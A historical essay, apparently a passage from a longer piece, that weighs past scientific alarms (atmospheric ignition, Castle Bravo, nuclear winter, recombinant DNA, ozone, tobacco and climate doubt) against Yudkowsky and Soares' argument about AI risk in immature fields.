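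Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Fermi's 10% themselves in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. The story partly supports their view of immature fields, because nobody built a bomb until physicists had settled these questions. But they also write that an observer could have seen the physicists' disagreement and guessed that no bomb was coming soon. An observer who guessed this in 1933 would have been right for just under twelve years, and one who guessed it in early 1939 for six and a half.

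### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist who later championed the hydrogen bomb, raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could make the air burn. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the heat made two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they would release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. That energy might make nearby nuclei fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

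The fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Teller and two colleagues deliberately assumed that they fuse very easily. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, had already judged the danger very low before the first test in July 1945, but Teller's group didn't write up the full argument until 1946. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates in the 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

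The people involved later disagreed about how large the risk had seemed. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, would have stopped the project if the chance exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe answered in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure.

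Kent's doubt seems justified, because the calculation compared two rates and didn't produce a probability. The physicists could still have overlooked something. If there was one chance in 1,000 that their argument contained a serious mistake, and one chance in 100 that such a mistake hid a real danger, the risk was one in 100,000, about three times Compton's limit. Both inputs are invented, but experts at the same laboratory did soon overlook something important.

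### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the American government had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. According to an Atomic Energy Commission memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The commission had asked its General Advisory Committee (1949) for advice, and all eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb. The majority argued in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (Oppenheimer, 1949) that the bomb's "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate opinion that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing", but they tied America's promise not to build it to similar promises from other countries.

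The commissioners were split, and Teller and Lawrence lobbied hard in favour. Few people on either side doubted that the weapon would be terrible, but the two sides disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did, which no physicist could calculate. President Truman approved the work in January 1950. The advisers had estimated a better than even chance of success within five years, and the first hydrogen device exploded less than three years after Truman's approval.

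By 1954 the physics looked mature. On 1 March the United States tested a new design, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that the designers expected five to six megatons and got 15. Only 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was the light form they wanted. They had treated the heavier 60% as nearly inert, but fast neutrons in the explosion split it too and produced more fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. A history by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes the evacuation of three atolls and calls Castle Bravo the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians.

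A survey of the designers before the test would have found close agreement on a figure that was too low by a factor of at least 2.5.

### Nuclear winter

Scientists were still arguing about the effects of a thermonuclear war forty years after the Manhattan Project. In 1983 five American researchers, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun for months. In their main scenario, land far from the sea cooled to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. Their model had no oceans or winds. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider added both in 1986, they found much milder cooling. They gave the most apocalyptic version of the forecast "a vanishingly low level of probability", though they still thought failed harvests could kill a great many people.

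Since 2007 other groups using modern climate models have projected years of cooling even after a smaller war between India and Pakistan. Their critics think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Both sides accept that smoke blocks sunlight, but they disagree about how cities burn and how high the smoke rises, which nobody can test at full scale.

This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because nobody disputed that the bombs alone could kill hundreds of millions of people. But experts in a field with excellent physics have disagreed for more than forty years about whether countries far from the war would starve, which is an essential question about a "global catastrophe".

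### Dangerous before anyone understood it

Gunpowder, steam boilers and radium all killed people before anyone had a good theory of them. By the ninth century, Chinese alchemists were mixing saltpetre, sulphur and carbon-rich substances such as honey, and one text warns that people who tried this had burned their faces and even the house they were working in. Armies used gunpowder for centuries before chemists could explain why it burns without air. In 1654 a powder store blew up in the Dutch city of Delft, destroying much of the city and killing at least a hundred people. In the late 18th century, Lavoisier and others recognized that saltpetre supplies the oxygen, but better chemistry didn't immediately make powder safer. In 1788 Lavoisier attended a trial of a new powder made with a recently discovered salt, and the powder exploded, killing two people.

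Steam boilers were blowing up long before physicists worked out thermodynamics around 1850. One popular theory was that an overheated boiler turned water into hydrogen, which then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this theory with government money and found it was wrong. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one, with proper inspections, in 1852. Even so, the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded in 1865, killing more than 1,100 people. Thermodynamics explained how engines turn heat into work, but stronger metal, inspections and shared engineering standards made boilers safe.

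Companies sold radium in tonics and luminous paint even though its danger was partly known. Doctors had seen it burn skin by about 1900, and Badash and colleagues report that Pierre Curie warned in his 1905 Nobel lecture that it could cause paralysis and death. From 1917, young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with it, shaping the brush tips with their lips. By the mid-1920s several had died. When a Harvard scientist their employer had hired blamed the radium, the company concealed his findings.

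These cases show that people can build dangerous things without understanding them, but not how often this happens. Nobody keeps a list of the weapons and machines that inventors failed to build because they knew too little, so Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right that immaturity *usually* means safety.

Perhaps the important factor is whether people can improve the technology by trial and error. Powder makers and boiler makers could try a different mixture or a higher pressure and keep what worked. Nobody could have discovered how to make an atomic bomb that way, because it requires kilograms of a material that hardly exists in nature in pure form. AI developers make a great deal of progress by trying things out, so in this respect AI is more like a boiler than an atomic bomb.

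### Genes from different species

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make *recombinant DNA* by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to AI Impacts, colleagues persuaded him to stop because the bacteria might escape and spread. In 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked biologists everywhere to pause certain experiments.

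The biologists had no theory for estimating the size of the risk. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the request for a pause and soon decided it was a mistake. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the eventual rules were far too lax. Everyone kept to the pause anyway. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to let most experiments resume under strict conditions and to forbid the most dangerous. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded.

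Researchers then tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. They found in 1979 that the mice did not become infected, although the virus itself infects mice very easily. The institutes relaxed the rules in stages, and nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of work. Berg said in 2007 that the committee had "overestimated the risks", but that caution was sensible because it had no data. In 2015 he recalled that its members had privately believed there was little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". Anyone who heard only the public warning would have thought the members were more worried than they were.

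The pause delayed most laboratories by less than a year. It was also easy to undo, which is probably why people who disagreed about the danger could accept it.

### Ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and break apart. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Laboratory chemistry supported each step, but nobody had observed any loss of ozone. CFC makers said the theory was unproven, and DuPont, the largest, promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that its products were harmful.

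The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone would eventually disappear if people kept releasing CFCs:

| Report | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The estimates swung because chemists kept remeasuring the reaction speeds and found that some reactions were far faster than they had assumed. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before the estimates had settled, and a few other countries did the same.

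In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Only months earlier, at the end of 1984, a reasonable person might have decided that the alarm had been exaggerated. None of the models had predicted the loss, because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles during the polar winter. As with the lithium in Castle Bravo, nobody had included the process that caused the error, so even the full range of published estimates was far too narrow for Antarctica.

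Scientists at first disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and some blamed winds or the solar cycle. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century. That month, scientists using research aircraft over Antarctica found that ozone was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest, but they didn't announce this until two weeks after the signing. Governments later strengthened the treaty into an almost complete ban. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and scientists expect the hole to close in about 2066.

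### Doubt as a product

In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States found that people with lung cancer were much more likely to be smokers than people without it. Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of the time, objected that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Fisher was a paid adviser to the tobacco industry, but his objection was serious, and other scientists could test it.

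Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered it in 1959. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene multiplies the risk of cancer by *R*. If a share *s* of smokers and a share *n* of non-smokers carry the gene, then

smokers' risk / non-smokers' risk = (1 + *s*(*R* − 1)) / (1 + *n*(*R* − 1))

However large *R* is, this ratio can't exceed *s* / *n*. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. Heavy smokers had an even higher risk, so the gene would also have to be more common among people who smoked more, and nobody knew of anything like that.

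Tobacco company leaders met in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm. The next month they announced a research body that for decades emphasized how much remained unknown about smoking's harms. "Doubt is our product", one company's executive wrote in 1969. By then, official reports in Britain (1962) and the United States (1964) had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, compared with roughly one in nine today, but millions of people died from smoking in the meantime.

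The same thing happened with climate change, where the experts took longer to agree. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 to review the research. It moved slowly on whether people were already warming the planet:

| Report | The panel's conclusion about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | It could take ten years or more to be sure |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence |
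| 2001 | Likely the main cause of recent warming (above 66%) |
| 2007 | Very likely (above 90%) |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (above 95%) |
| 2021 | Unequivocal that people have warmed the climate |

Some scientists honestly doubted the early conclusions about global warming, and later data gradually resolved their doubts. Meanwhile, the Global Climate Coalition, a group of oil, coal and car companies, told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. Its own technical advisers had written in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". Exxon's scientists had been predicting the warming fairly accurately since the late 1970s. Countries agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half, and the world is now well over 1 °C warmer than before industrialization.

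An outsider can't easily separate paid doubt from honest doubt. Fisher's funding looked suspicious, but he offered a specific theory that could have been proved wrong. In their campaigns, the companies mostly repeated general claims of uncertainty and proposed no rival theory that made better predictions. Outsiders could see that difference at the time, but the documents showing what the companies believed in private came out much later, often through lawsuits.

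### Telling the alarms apart

| Alarm | Raised | What did most to test it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1933 | Neutrons from split uranium, 1939 | Justified |
| Burning atmosphere | 1942 | Calculation, then the first test in 1945 | False |
| Smoking and lung cancer | 1950 | Long-term studies of smokers in the 1950s | Justified |
| Recombinant DNA | early 1970s | Infection tests in mice, 1979 | False, as far as anyone knows |
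| Ozone loss | 1974 | The Antarctic hole and chlorine flights, 1985 to 1987 | Justified |
| Nuclear winter | 1983 | No full test is possible | Still disputed |

The amount of disagreement doesn't distinguish justified alarms from false ones. Biologists disagreed about recombinant DNA and chemists about ozone, but only the danger to ozone was real. A detailed mechanism didn't distinguish them either, since the mistaken fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere also had one.

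Experts often asked whether the feared event would already have happened in nature. In 1999, when some people feared that a new particle collider in New York might destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The argument was good because the collisions were similar. Rutherford had similarly reasoned that if atoms could explode, they would have done so long ago "on this ancient planet". In 1939 Frisch took the existence of uranium deposits as a sign that a chain reaction was impossible. Both overlooked that people can purify and arrange materials in ways that don't occur in nature. The argument can't be applied to superintelligence, which has no natural counterpart.

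Tests worked better where they were possible. Szilard's test took one afternoon, and the biologists' tests, which used mice, took a few years. A careful reader could have known by 1959 that smoking causes cancer, and by 1979 that the fear about gut bacteria was probably exaggerated. Nobody could have known either of these things when the alarms were first raised, and anyone who judged the ozone alarm by the latest estimate in 1984 would have been wrong.

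Government action depended on cost as well as on expert agreement. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans while estimates of ozone loss were still changing widely, because cheap substitutes were available. Nothing comparably cheap could replace fossil fuels, and emissions kept rising long after experts agreed that burning them warms the climate. A pause in AI development would be expensive for the companies involved, so expert consensus alone might not bring one about.

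The table can't show how often alarms prove justified, because its cases were chosen to include both justified and false alarms. Human extinction poses a worse problem, because nobody would be left to record a justified alarm. Suppose people face six independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. They have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of surviving all six, and if they do, all six warnings will look like false alarms. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors can treat their survival as evidence that the dangers were small.
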